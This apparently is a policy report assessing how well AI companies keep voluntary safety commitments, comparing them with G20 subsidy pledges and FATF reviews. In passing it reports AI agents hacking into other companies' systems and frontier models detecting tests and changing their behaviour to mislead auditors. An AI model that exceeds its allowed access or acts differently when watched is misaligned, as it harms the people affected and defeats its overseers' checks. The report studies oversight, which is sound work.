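The companies said they would follow these commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. The first version applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so it did not cover the models of a company that stayed behind its rivals. In September the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the company's own best one. The White House did not set up a way to check compliance.

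Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked all 16 companies against 30 indicators, which they drew from the wording of the eight commitments. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: cybersecurity around the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. A company scored 1 on an indicator if it had published documents showing that it met it, and 0 otherwise, even if it had partly complied. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

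The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed less than six months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Labelling AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
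| Sharing information | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

The top score is somewhat inflated because half the companies had nothing to label. They made no models that produce sound or images, and the researchers gave them full marks. Without those marks, the overall average would be about 50%. The other eight companies averaged 84%, which is higher than the average for any other commitment. Apple was the only one of the eight to score zero.

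The two figures for model weights differ because the study gives Palantir, a data analysis company, 0% for this commitment in the text and 100% in the detailed results. No other company scored above 67%, and at least ten scored zero. Some that scored zero mostly do not develop models and so have few weights to protect, which is one reason Wang and colleagues think companies in different businesses should make different commitments.

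Some individual indicators are more informative than the averages. All 16 companies described their models' capabilities, which they would want to advertise anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arranged to share non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the American AI Safety Institute direct access to their models. They were also the only companies whose red-teaming covered every risk on the White House's list, which ranges from chemical weapons to models that copy themselves. No company met the indicator on helping citizens understand the technology.

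### What a zero means

Wang and colleagues used only information the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, excluding leaks, press reports and outside analysis. A zero can therefore mean that a company did nothing, or that it did what it promised but published nothing about it. Public reporting was the only commitment that required companies to publish anything.

This matters most for security, because a description of a company's defences could help an attacker. If Meta had privately satisfied all three indicators on model weights, its true score would be 77%, level with Google, rather than the 67% it received. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the problem but point out that each security indicator was satisfied by at least one company, so some disclosure must be possible. They also think companies that make promises in public should expect the public to ask for evidence.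 That is a good defence of the study as a test of accountability, but the scores probably make companies' conduct look worse than it is.

The scoring is more generous in another respect, because companies got credit for a helpful step even if they also undermined it. Meta got its point for protecting children because it worked with two child protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. The Toronto subsidy scores had a similar weakness.

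The study gives better evidence of its reliability than the Toronto scores do, because it reports that its two markers agreed 76% of the time. With only two possible marks, they would have agreed about half the time by chance, so their agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording, such as the promise to "advance privacy". One indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points, so a single disputed mark could erase OpenAI's lead over Anthropic.

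The companies' 53% and the G7 governments' 92% on AI are not directly comparable. Governments get half marks for partial compliance while companies get none, and the governments had mostly promised to hold discussions.

The scores also cannot show how much the White House commitments changed what companies did. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that joined in September 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signers' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, some of the best scores are for things companies would have done anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report after six months on what they did to keep each promise, partly to find out whether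 the companies changed anything.

The study's evidence is now almost two years old. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI but did not cancel the companies' commitments. Several signatories have since published safety frameworks under the Seoul code or reports under the Hiroshima code. The same researchers would probably score some companies higher today because of these documents, even if the companies had not changed how they work.

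### The Hiroshima code and its reports

The G7's 2023 *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* lists 11 actions. Many repeat the White House commitments, such as red-teaming, protecting model weights and rewarding people who report flaws. Others are new, such as publishing a risk management policy and protecting personal data and copyright. The G7 qualified many actions with phrases like "where appropriate" and "where feasible". It also wrote that organisations should not develop or deploy systems that pose "substantial risks to safety, security and human rights", but did not define "substantial".

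The G7 calls on developers to follow the code, but unlike the White House commitments, the code has no fixed list of companies that signed it, so a developer that ignores it has broken no promise. The G7 governments made one promise of their own, to develop proposals for monitoring, and they kept it. The OECD tested a set of questions with 20 organisations in 2024 and opened a public reporting system at the Paris summit in February 2025.

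Participants answer 39 questions on topics such as how they identify risks, secure their systems and handle incidents. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) found that 24 organisations had reported by late November 2025, including nine Japanese and seven American ones. A twenty-fifth report arrived in December. Participants include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as telecommunications companies, consultancies and a Korean preparatory school.

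By the end of November 2026, the OECD's public list had 35 new reports from that year, up from 25 in the first round. Reports are due every year, but nine of the 25 first-round organisations, including Amazon, had gone more than a year without filing another. Meta, xAI, Nvidia and the leading French developer, Mistral, had never reported. The OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* records that Meta and Mistral had both belonged to the task force that helped to design the system.

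Some of the missing companies had promised to take part. In May 2026, the OECD (2026) launched a simpler version of the questions and named 55 organisations that had pledged to complete it, including Amazon and Mistral. It encouraged them to report by 1 September, but by the end of November about 20 of the 55 had a 2026 report on the list. The others may still file, because the OECD accepts reports at any time. But filling in a questionnaire is one of the easiest promises for an AI company to keep, and more than half of these organisations had not done it after six months.

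Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that an organisation is eligible, that it has answered every question and that the links work, but they do not check whether the answers are true. The OECD may remove an organisation from its list of participants for giving inaccurate information or acting inconsistently with its report, but somebody else would first have to discover the problem. In the G20's peer reviews, by contrast, foreign officials could add to a government's account.

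The reports would be hard to check anyway. Bogen and colleagues found that most organisations did not clearly separate what they were already doing from what they planned to do. Many described red-teaming, but few gave figures, such as error rates, that would show how well it worked. Of the first 24 reports, 13 described company-wide practices, 10 mixed these with details of particular models, and only one mainly discussed specific models. A customer may therefore be unable to find out from a report whether a particular model has been tested.

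The companies with the most to report did not always give the most detail. Some large developers mainly linked to documents they had already published, which they can later change or delete. Microsoft's report was 60 pages long, while Anthropic's was ten, less than half the length of the report from MGOIT, a Romanian firm with fewer than ten employees. Length is a poor measure of quality, but the variation makes the companies hard to compare. Some companies may prefer this, since participants objected when researchers at the University of Tokyo proposed scoring or ranking the reports.

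Bogen and colleagues are more positive about the effects inside companies. They found that preparing a report can help an organisation clarify who is responsible for what, find gaps and bring scattered policies together. As with Indonesia's peer review, the better information is a benefit, but it is not evidence that anyone behaved differently afterwards.

### Seoul and the safety frameworks

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more had joined by February 2025. The code covers fewer subjects than the Hiroshima code but requires more on each. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025, according to the text in AGORA, an archive of AI policies (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). The framework had to set thresholds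 at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless the company reduced them, and explain what the company would do if a model reached one.

This was the easiest promise to check in any of the four codes, because it had a date and required a public document. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese ones (MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI), had still not published a framework by November 2025. At most 12 companies could therefore have met the Paris deadline nine months earlier.

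Publishing a framework was only part of the promise. Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, reported that most of the original 16 companies, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had left at least one part unfulfilled. This is a strict standard, since a company could fail it with a framework that was good in most respects.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the contents of the 12 frameworks on how each company identifies, analyses, reduces and governs risk. They work at SaferAI, a French organisation that had also been on the Hiroshima task force. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was about 18%.

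A company could get a low grade on this scale without breaking its promise, since none of the signatories had promised to manage risk as nuclear operators do. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young industry. But they calculate that a company could score 54% just by matching the best existing company practice on each criterion. Most of the frameworks were therefore well below what companies had already shown to be possible.

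The frameworks' main weakness was imprecision. Stelling and colleagues found the commitments so vague that readers could not easily predict what a company would do, judge whether its planned response was adequate or tell whether it had kept its word. This conflicts with the Seoul code, under which it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. Because governments had not produced the thresholds they promised for Paris, each company had to decide which risks were intolerable, much as each G20 member decided which subsidies were inefficient.

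### The promise to stop

Most of these clauses cost a large developer little. Red-teaming needs staff and computers, and a safety framework needs a few months of work. One clause in the Seoul code could cost far more, because it commits a company "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if the company cannot keep the model's risks below its thresholds.

The company makes all three decisions that determine whether this clause applies. It sets the threshold, estimates how much risk remains after its safeguards, and judges whether better safeguards could reduce that risk further. The Seoul code allows the threshold to be defined by what the model is capable of or by the likelihood of harm. Suppose tests show that a model can help a beginner make a dangerous chemical, and the company adds a filter that stops 99 of every 100 attempts to get this help. The model would still be over a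 threshold based on capability, because the filter doesn't remove the capability, but the company could argue that the filter had brought the model below a threshold based on the likelihood of harm.

Now suppose the model would earn $500 million a month and a better filter would take four months to build. Waiting would cost the company $2 billion in sales, and more if customers left for a rival. The code has no penalty for releasing the model sooner. By the enforcement theorists' reasoning, the company will wait only if it expects waiting to bring at least $2 billion in benefits, for example by avoiding lawsuits, a disaster or the loss of its customers' trust. Those benefits could be large but are uncertain, while the lost sales are immediate.

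A company might also argue that stopping alone would achieve nothing, because its competitors would carry on. The strength of this argument depends on the danger. If a criminal wants help with a weapon and two models can provide it, withholding one may hardly reduce the risk. But a company that stops alone can reduce the risk of accidents. Suppose two companies each have a model with an independent 10% chance of causing a serious accident. The chance of at least one accident is 19% if both go ahead and 10% if one stops. The danger of accidents is real, since OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed incidents in which their AI agents hacked into other companies' systems.

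A promise to stop only if competitors stop too would be easier to keep but much weaker. Each company could point to another that was carrying on, and would be judging its rivals' progress from outside. If every developer made the same conditional promise, they could all keep it without any of them stopping. The condition would be more reasonable if an independent party could verify what each company was doing.

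The Seoul code has no such condition, but it says that companies' approaches "may evolve in the future", provided that they publish the changes and their reasons. A company that weakened its promise to stop and explained why could argue that it was still following the code. At least two of the frameworks published around the Paris summit already came with disclaimers that readers could take as permission to abandon a safeguard if competitors did worse.

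Compliance with this clause is also very hard to observe. A company may never stop because its models are safe, its thresholds are lenient or its tests understate the risk, and outsiders cannot easily tell which. The clause covers development as well as release, and outsiders see even less of models still in training or used only internally.

### The White House Accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The agreement is one page long and describes four layers of control, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*:

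- Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. This covers cyber, biological and chemical risks, and includes making sure that models do not break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the same thing.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from both and oversees the whole arrangement.

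The outside auditor is the most important addition. The earlier codes encouraged outside testing of models, but here the auditor examines whether the company's controls work. This is closer to a financial audit, except that financial auditors work to common standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a testing method. The companies have promised to meet regularly to develop standards. Until they agree on some, a company could hire a lenient auditor, or give a good one a narrow task, and still keep its promise.

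The accord is not legally enforceable. Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it a starting point for standards across the industry. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Trump also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but did not name any members or explain how it would work.

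Two months is too short to judge compliance, but anyone could easily make a first check by asking each company to name its auditor and the members of its board committee. Finding out what the auditor concluded would be harder, because the reports go to the company's own board.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses three conditions for accountability: outsiders must be able to see what a company does, a competent body must be able to make the company explain itself, and that body must be able to impose consequences. Under the accord, only the board committee has all three powers, and its members have a duty to the company. Rost compares six ways of governing AI and says companies' voluntary commitments have the weakest institutional design. He acknowledges that these are one person's judgements. He includes voluntary commitments because they are what currently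 governs the most capable systems.

He also raises a problem that auditors of fossil fuel subsidies never had. Recent AI models can detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour, whereas a tax break works the same way whether or not anyone is auditing it. Someone auditing an AI model may therefore get a misleading result even with a good test, full access and an honest company.

Companies can also choose which codes to join. The table shows what seven large American developers and Mistral have done under each.

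| Company | White House 2023: score | Hiroshima: years reported | Seoul 2024 | Accord 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 2025, 2026 | Signed | Signed |
| Anthropic | 80% | 2025, 2026 | Signed | Signed |
| Google | 77% | 2025, probably 2026 | Signed | Signed |
| Microsoft | 73% | 2025, 2026 | Signed | Did not sign |
| Amazon | 67% | 2025 | Signed | Did not sign |
| Meta | 67% | None | Signed | Signed |
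| xAI | Did not sign | None | Signed | Signed |
| Mistral | Did not sign | None | Signed | Did not sign |

Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have taken part in all four. Meta and xAI signed the accord but have never filed a Hiroshima report. Microsoft has filed two reports but did not sign the accord, although its chief executive attended the meeting. Signing is a poor guide to how careful a company is. Because participation varies, no code covers every important developer, and an average score covers only the companies that chose to take part.

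### Voluntary clauses in law

Three of the four codes allow for later regulation. The White House commitments were to last until regulations replaced them. The G7 wrote that companies should follow the Hiroshima code while governments developed more lasting rules. The accord leaves open the possibility that its measures will become law. Some of the same clauses are already law in the European Union and California.

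The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Developers of the most powerful ones must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains in detail how to do this. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still show in some other way that it meets its duties under the Act. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

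That chapter contains a version of the promise to stop. Signatories may go ahead with a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable, and they must bring in independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. The company still decides whether the risks are acceptable, as it does under the Seoul code, but now it has to justify that decision to a regulator. From August 2026, the Act lets the European Commission fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, which would take away the sales that made an early release worthwhile.

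California instead requires large frontier developers by law to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 29 September 2025, a year before the White House Accord, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law does not set a required level of safety for models, so each company still writes its own framework. But a company that breaks its framework can now face a civil penalty, which the Seoul code did not impose.

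The Californian law shares a weakness with the Seoul code. A developer can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The vaguer a framework is, the harder it is to prove a breach, so the law gives companies a reason to promise less. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which would make almost no difference in the earlier example, where waiting for a better filter would cost $2 billion. A court case might embarrass the company more than the fine would.

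## What the climate record does and does not predict for frontier AI codes

Governments choose their own promises. If they mostly promise what they already intend to do, they will comply well, but their record will be weak evidence of how they would treat a harder promise. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) raised this selection problem in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, a reply to the managerial view that there is little need for penalties. The same problem affects summit pledges and codes for AI companies.

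They illustrate this with school orchestras. A school board member attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras rehearse 75% less than they used to, and fifteen in a district that has made no cuts. The players make few mistakes in either district, so she concludes that rehearsals don't matter. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier music. To learn anything from the number of mistakes, she would also have to know how difficult the pieces were.

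### Eighty per cent compliance and no effect

Suppose a club makes ten promises. Eight require only what its members were already going to do, and they keep all eight. The other two are expensive, and they break both. The club's compliance is 80%, but its effectiveness is zero because the members would have acted the same way if they had never met.

A second club makes ten promises that all require its members to change what they do, and they keep four. Their compliance is only 40%, but they did four things they would not otherwise have done. Ranking the clubs by compliance would still put the first one higher, even though its promises changed nothing.

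A promise that was only partly kept may also have had an effect. If members of the first club had carried out half of each expensive promise because they had made it, a strict count would still put compliance at 80%. The Toronto scale would put it at 90%, since eight full marks and two partial ones average +0.8. Neither figure would show that the whole effect came from the two promises they failed to keep in full.

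Downs and colleagues argue that many agreements, like the first eight promises, require little beyond what the parties would have done anyway. SALT II, an arms control agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%, in line with both sides' existing plans. The G20's 2021 promise on coal finance was similar, because the main lenders had already announced most of it. The promises behind the G7's 92% score on AI were also similar, because they mostly committed governments to talk.

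The selection problem is worse for AI companies because they can also decide whether to sign, so a code's average score covers only the companies that found its terms acceptable. Low climate scores are no easier to apply to AI codes. The subsidy pledge may have scored badly because it was harder to keep than most G20 promises. If so, its record is a poor guide to compliance with an AI clause that requires an annual meeting.

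### Can an easy promise still change conduct?

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, accept that governments mainly join treaties they expect to keep, but argue that treaties still influence governments after they join. A government may join in good faith and later face a temptation to cheat that it did not foresee. It will try harder to resist than a government that never joined, because it has staked its reputation on complying.

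Simmons and Hopkins's evidence concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's rules, under which governments agree not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions. Simmons had earlier estimated that accepting the article made a government up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. Another political scientist corrected for selection and still found an effect of 13 points. Simmons and Hopkins reran that analysis with and without the correction, which lowered the estimate by only about four points. Most of the gap between the two estimates came from other statistical choices, such as how to allow for the time since a country's last restrictions.

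Simmons and Hopkins argue that treaties bind partly because a government has to assemble political support to ratify one and risks more of its reputation than it would with a policy announcement. This argument applies less strongly to voluntary codes, which a company can join with a signature and a press release. The company's signature is therefore weaker evidence of its intentions and probably a weaker restraint on its later conduct.

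But one part of their argument applies unusually well to AI. When companies signed the Seoul code in May 2024, the promise not to release a model with intolerable risks cost them little if they had no such model, but it could cost them billions once they do. A promise that required little when a company signed it can require much more as the technology improves, and good compliance in the early years then doesn't predict later compliance.

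### Subsidies and AI codes compared

The climate record helps predict compliance with AI codes only where the same causes affect compliance in both cases. The last column of the table shows how each difference affects the chance that companies and governments will keep AI codes, compared with the chance that G20 members would keep the subsidy pledge.

| Respect | Subsidy pledge | Voluntary AI codes | Effect on AI compliance |
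|---|---|---|---|
| Vague terms | "Inefficient" | "Intolerable", "where appropriate" | About the same |
| Self-reporting | Members' own lists, with outside estimates for comparison | Companies' own reports, with few outside figures | Less likely |
| Penalties | None | None in the codes, but some laws punish similar breaches | More likely |
| Rivalry | Slight | Intense, among companies and among states | Less likely |
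| Number of actors | Twenty members with hundreds of measures | A dozen or so leading developers | More likely |
| Who must act | Governments, often with parliaments | Company managers | More likely for cheap steps |
| Who pays | Fuel users and producers | Developers and their investors | More likely |
| Visibility of a breach | Fuel prices and tax laws are mostly public | Releases are public, but training and security are not | Less likely |
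| Speed of change | Slow | Fast | Less likely |

Self-reporting is a more serious weakness in AI codes than in fuel subsidy pledges. When Saudi Arabia reported that it had no subsidies, anyone could compare this with an IEA estimate based on fuel prices. If a company reports that its model weights are secure, outsiders have no comparable figure to check the claim against.

Penalties matter more as promises get deeper. In an example from Downs and colleagues, two countries with tariffs of 100% agree to lower them. An agreement to cut tariffs by 5% will hold if each country expects cheating to bring two periods of high tariffs. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, and even a permanent return to high tariffs cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. These figures depend on the costs and benefits assumed in the model, but the pattern probably applies to AI as well. A code with no penalties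 may be enough to get companies to publish a policy, but far too weak to make one give up its best product. European law makes compliance more likely among the companies it covers, because it allows regulators to withdraw a model from sale.

The tariff example also shows why rivalry is a harder problem for AI. If one country breaks a tariff agreement, another can punish it by raising its own tariffs again. If one developer releases a dangerous model early, a competitor can respond by releasing its own, which reduces the first company's advantage but exposes the public to two dangerous models. Developers have no obvious way to punish one another that doesn't defeat the purpose of the code.

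Company managers can act faster than governments. The head of an AI company can order a safety test this week, while President Obama could not get Congress to end tax breaks for oil in eight years. However, the governments that negotiate a voluntary code cannot order the test themselves. Some clauses also need cooperation from firms outside the code. For example, a label on an AI-generated photograph is of little use if social networks remove it. Wang and colleagues point out that voluntary measures are less likely to reorganise supply chains, so even a well-meaning company may struggle to comply.

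Downs and colleagues show how much visibility matters with the example of oil tankers. From 1954 to 1978, governments tried to limit the oil that tankers discharged at sea, but discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit or more. Governments then agreed to require separate tanks for ballast water. The tanks were expensive and took up cargo space, but almost every owner installed them. Inspectors could check the equipment in port, and port authorities could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate. Detention cost the operator about $20,000 a day.

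An AI code could similarly require things an inspector can check, such as a named auditor or a record of who has had access to the model weights. This would help most where the obstacle is secrecy. Rost contrasts a statistical tool used in American criminal sentencing, which a court could understand if its maker disclosed how it works, with frontier models that can detect when they are being tested. Rost offers the contrast as a hypothesis and warns that the arrangements for frontier models may also be weaker for reasons unrelated to the technology.

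AI changes quickly, so fixed definitions go out of date. The first White House commitments set their threshold at the models of July 2023, such as GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and DALL-E 2, and almost all of today's leading models would exceed it. Fast change gives companies legitimate reasons to revise their promises and makes dishonest revisions harder to recognise. It also means outsiders may learn in less than fifteen years whether a company keeps a difficult promise.

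### Undefined thresholds and "inefficient" subsidies

The best argument for the analogy is that AI companies interpret their own commitments, as G20 members did when they decided which of their own subsidies were inefficient. Because each member made that judgment itself, Britain could add tax breaks for oil and gas without clearly breaking the pledge.

Companies are similarly free to define "intolerable" in the Seoul code. Suppose two companies find that their models give a beginner equally useful help with a dangerous virus. One company has set its threshold at "meaningful" help to a beginner, and the other at a "substantial" increase in the likelihood of mass deaths. Each can conclude that its model is below its threshold and release it. Critics may think both decisions reckless, but they will struggle to show that either company broke its promise.

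Climate pledges and AI codes both use vague terms partly because the party that chooses a definition is also the one a strict definition would burden. Vague terms also help negotiators reach agreement. Downs and colleagues describe how governments reached consensus on a Mediterranean protection plan by removing any meaningful restrictions on dumping. The plan included no way to enforce the minimal limits that remained, and pollution increased.

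Vague wording complicates predictions because it makes a promise easier to keep on paper but less likely to change anything. If governments leave the thresholds undefined, companies could have excellent compliance scores and behave exactly as they would have without a code. Wang and colleagues recommend that each commitment specify its goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. Governments could still write AI commitments this way, and the comparison with the pledge on "inefficient" subsidies would then be much weaker.

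### A few companies and no motorists

The best argument against the analogy is that an AI code has fewer parties to monitor and would provoke far less public opposition. Fossil fuel subsidies are spread across the budgets and price controls of twenty governments, while there are only a few leading AI developers. Millions of people notice when subsidy cuts make petrol more expensive, but hardly anyone will protest if a company takes another month to test a model they have never used.

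Some G20 evidence supports the point about cost. Warren (2016), in *G20 Energy Commitments and Compliance*, compared compliance scores for different kinds of energy promises from 2008 to 2016. Members averaged 58% on seven assessed promises about fossil fuel subsidies and 88% on seven about clean energy. (Warren gives the second figure as 78% in one place, but the members' individual scores average about 88%.) The same governments made both sets of promises, the same organisation scored them, and neither set carried a penalty. One obvious difference is that clean energy programmes give people money, while subsidy reform takes it away. But the clean energy promises may also have required less change, and the comparison covers only fourteen promises.

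Having few frontier AI developers makes a code easier to monitor only if someone has the right to inspect them. A treasury is harder to survey than a company, but it normally has to publish a budget, while an AI company can keep its training runs and security failures private. With so few developers, a single one that stays outside the code also matters more.

Frontier AI codes may face strong political pressure even if they don't anger motorists the way climate policies can. Many violations of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main trade treaty before 1995, served small groups of producers. Downs and colleagues mention American restrictions on imported sugar, European payments to oilseed producers, and Japanese restrictions on beef and citrus. Leaders broke the rules because these groups rewarded them, and consumers did not punish them enough to outweigh the reward.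 Downs and colleagues think leaders deliberately kept the penalties in trade agreements low so that they could give in when such pressure was strong. AI developers are also a small group with a great deal of money at stake.

The argument against comparing AI codes to climate pledges is therefore stronger for clauses that cost companies little, such as testing a model and publishing a policy. For clauses that would delay or stop a valuable product, the G20's record on fossil fuel subsidies remains a reasonable warning. In that comparison, the AI companies correspond to the oil producers rather than the motorists.

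### The G20's record on financial regulation

After the 2008 financial crisis, the G20 also promised to regulate banks and financial markets more strictly. Average compliance with these promises was 75% by Warren's figures, 17 points higher than for fossil fuel subsidies. The Research Group had assessed only 20 of the 271 promises, so a different selection might have produced a noticeably different average.

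In 2009 the G20 leaders set up the Financial Stability Board to coordinate their work on financial regulation, and its members agreed to undergo peer reviews. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, wrote standards for how much capital banks need to absorb losses. Neither body can fine or otherwise punish a government, but national regulators turned many of the standards into binding rules and can penalise banks that break them.

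Large banks now hold much more capital than they did before the 2008 financial crisis. It is unclear how much of this is due to the G20, because governments that had just rescued their banks already wanted stricter rules. The selection problem applies here too, so a compliance score of 75% does not measure how much the G20 changed what governments did.

Financial regulation is still a closer parallel to AI codes than subsidies are in one respect. Governments made the promises, but private companies had to change what they did, and domestic law required them to. The European Union and California have begun to use law in the same way for AI, while the White House Accord leaves enforcement to the companies' own boards.

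Penalties do not explain all the differences between subjects. G20 members scored only 63% on trade promises, although the World Trade Organization (WTO) can authorise retaliation against governments that break its rules. Perhaps the G20's trade promises went further than the WTO's rules, or perhaps pressure from domestic producers outweighed the threat of retaliation.

### The Financial Action Task Force

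The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a better test of what review and penalties can do. The G7 countries created it in 1989 with the European Commission and eight other countries to combat money laundering, and it later added terrorist financing to its work. Its standards, known as the 40 Recommendations, are not based on a treaty, but FATF and its regional partner bodies now cover more than 200 jurisdictions.

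In FATF evaluations, foreign experts assess each country's laws and, increasingly, how well those laws work. FATF evaluates even powerful countries, whereas a G20 member could avoid a peer review of its subsidies by claiming to have none. In June 2026, FATF adopted new reports on Canada and Türkiye and removed Algeria and Namibia from its "grey list" after inspectors visited them (FATF 2026).

According to FATF's *grey list* (2026), a listed country has serious weaknesses that it has promised to correct within an agreed time. Listing does not itself restrict any transactions. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, argues that listing works through banks and investors, who treat the list as information about risk and may withhold capital from a listed country. That gives its government a reason to comply.

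In *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) estimate that grey-listing reduces flows of money into a country by 1.3% to 2.6% of its quarterly economic output. A country that leaves the list recovers only 40% to 70% of what it lost. The size of the penalty is still in dispute. Earlier research often found small or inconsistent effects, though one analysis of payment messages found that listed countries received 7% to 10% fewer payments.

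The system has been much better at producing laws than results. In a 2022 review, FATF found that 76% of countries had satisfactorily put its recommendations into law. The gap between law and practice is clearest in the rules on who really owns companies. About 52% of countries had the necessary laws, but only 9% met the requirements for effectiveness, according to Vixio's *More Work To Be Done, FATF Compliance Report Says*. According to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra, the 120 countries assessed largely treated the changes as a "check the box" exercise. Lagarda and Verastegui caution that their results concern money flows and do not show that money laundering has fallen.

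Governments could copy parts of this system for AI by having an independent body review developers and publish a list of those with serious weaknesses. Insurers, cloud computing companies and large customers might then demand improvements without any government imposing a fine. The body would need access to the developers and the trust of their customers, and no existing AI code provides for either.

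A G7 list would also have the least influence on the leading AI developers, where its influence would matter most. Lagarda and Verastegui find that the fall in inflows is concentrated in emerging and developing economies, especially those more open to foreign trade and capital. The leading AI developers are in the opposite position, because other companies and countries depend on them. The list would probably worry a small developer looking for customers more than it would worry OpenAI or the American government.

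Together, the two financial records suggest that the subsidy pledge is a poor guide to whether companies will adopt policies and submit to reviews. Clubs can achieve much of this when domestic regulators or markets penalize noncompliance. But FATF's record gives little reason to assume that better paperwork will make AI systems safer.

### Predictions by type of clause

The following predictions are this report's own inferences from the climate and finance records and the short history of AI codes, and the percentages are estimates based on judgement. Each prediction runs to the end of 2027. "Accord companies" are the six that signed the White House Accord, and a "flagship" is a company's most capable model at release.

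| Clause | Prediction | Confidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meet | Governments and companies hold at least four-fifths of the AI meetings they promise for a stated date, at most three months late | 90% | More than a fifth do not take place in that time |
| Publish | All accord companies have a public safety framework, but no more than two publish an outside auditor's full findings | 80% | A missing framework, or three or more full audits |
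| Report | Fewer than three-quarters of the organisations that filed a Hiroshima report in 2026 file another in 2027 | 70% | Three-quarters or more do so |
| Test | At least one accord company releases a flagship that no independent tester has examined beforehand | 80% | Independent testers confirm that they examined every flagship before release |
| Share | A company or government withholds at least one new American flagship from an allied country's official testers until after its release | 75% | The official testers of allied countries that have asked for access receive every flagship before release |
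| Restrain | No developer cites its own published threshold and withholds a model for six months while a rival sells a comparable one | 65% | One clear case |

Meetings take little effort to hold, and the governments and companies involved usually want to attend them. G7 and G20 members scored close to 100% on most of their promises to discuss AI, even though they disagreed about much else. The main danger is that an important participant changes its policy, as when the United States declined to join the other G7 countries in France's plan for a testing group. Such a change would more often leave a meeting with little substance than cause it to be cancelled.

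Companies will publish frameworks because they write the contents themselves and because European and Californian law now gives them another reason to. The finance record supports this, since countries found it much easier to adopt FATF's rules than to make them work. Companies have less reason to publish audit findings, which could embarrass them or help a competitor, and the accord requires the auditor to report only to the company's board.

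Later reports bring a company less attention than its first and take nearly as much effort. A company that describes its failures also looks worse than a competitor that files nothing. At least nine of the 25 organisations in the first Hiroshima round let more than a year pass without filing again, which is why the prediction's limit is three-quarters. Confidence in this prediction is lower because the OECD has shortened the questionnaire, and customers may begin to ask for it.

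Developers will continue to test their own models, if only because they need to know what they are selling. Outside testing before release is harder to secure because it takes time and the testers may find a reason for delay. The accord requires an outside check on a company's controls, but the company could meet that requirement without letting anyone examine a particular model. Outside testing before release would be more likely if large customers insisted on it before buying.

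Whether companies share information depends on who receives it. American companies have good reason to cooperate with Washington, which can restrict their sales. Foreign testers depend on both the company and the American government, as Britain's testers found during a short interruption in sharing in September 2026. Companies now release flagship models so often that even a brief interruption could coincide with a release.

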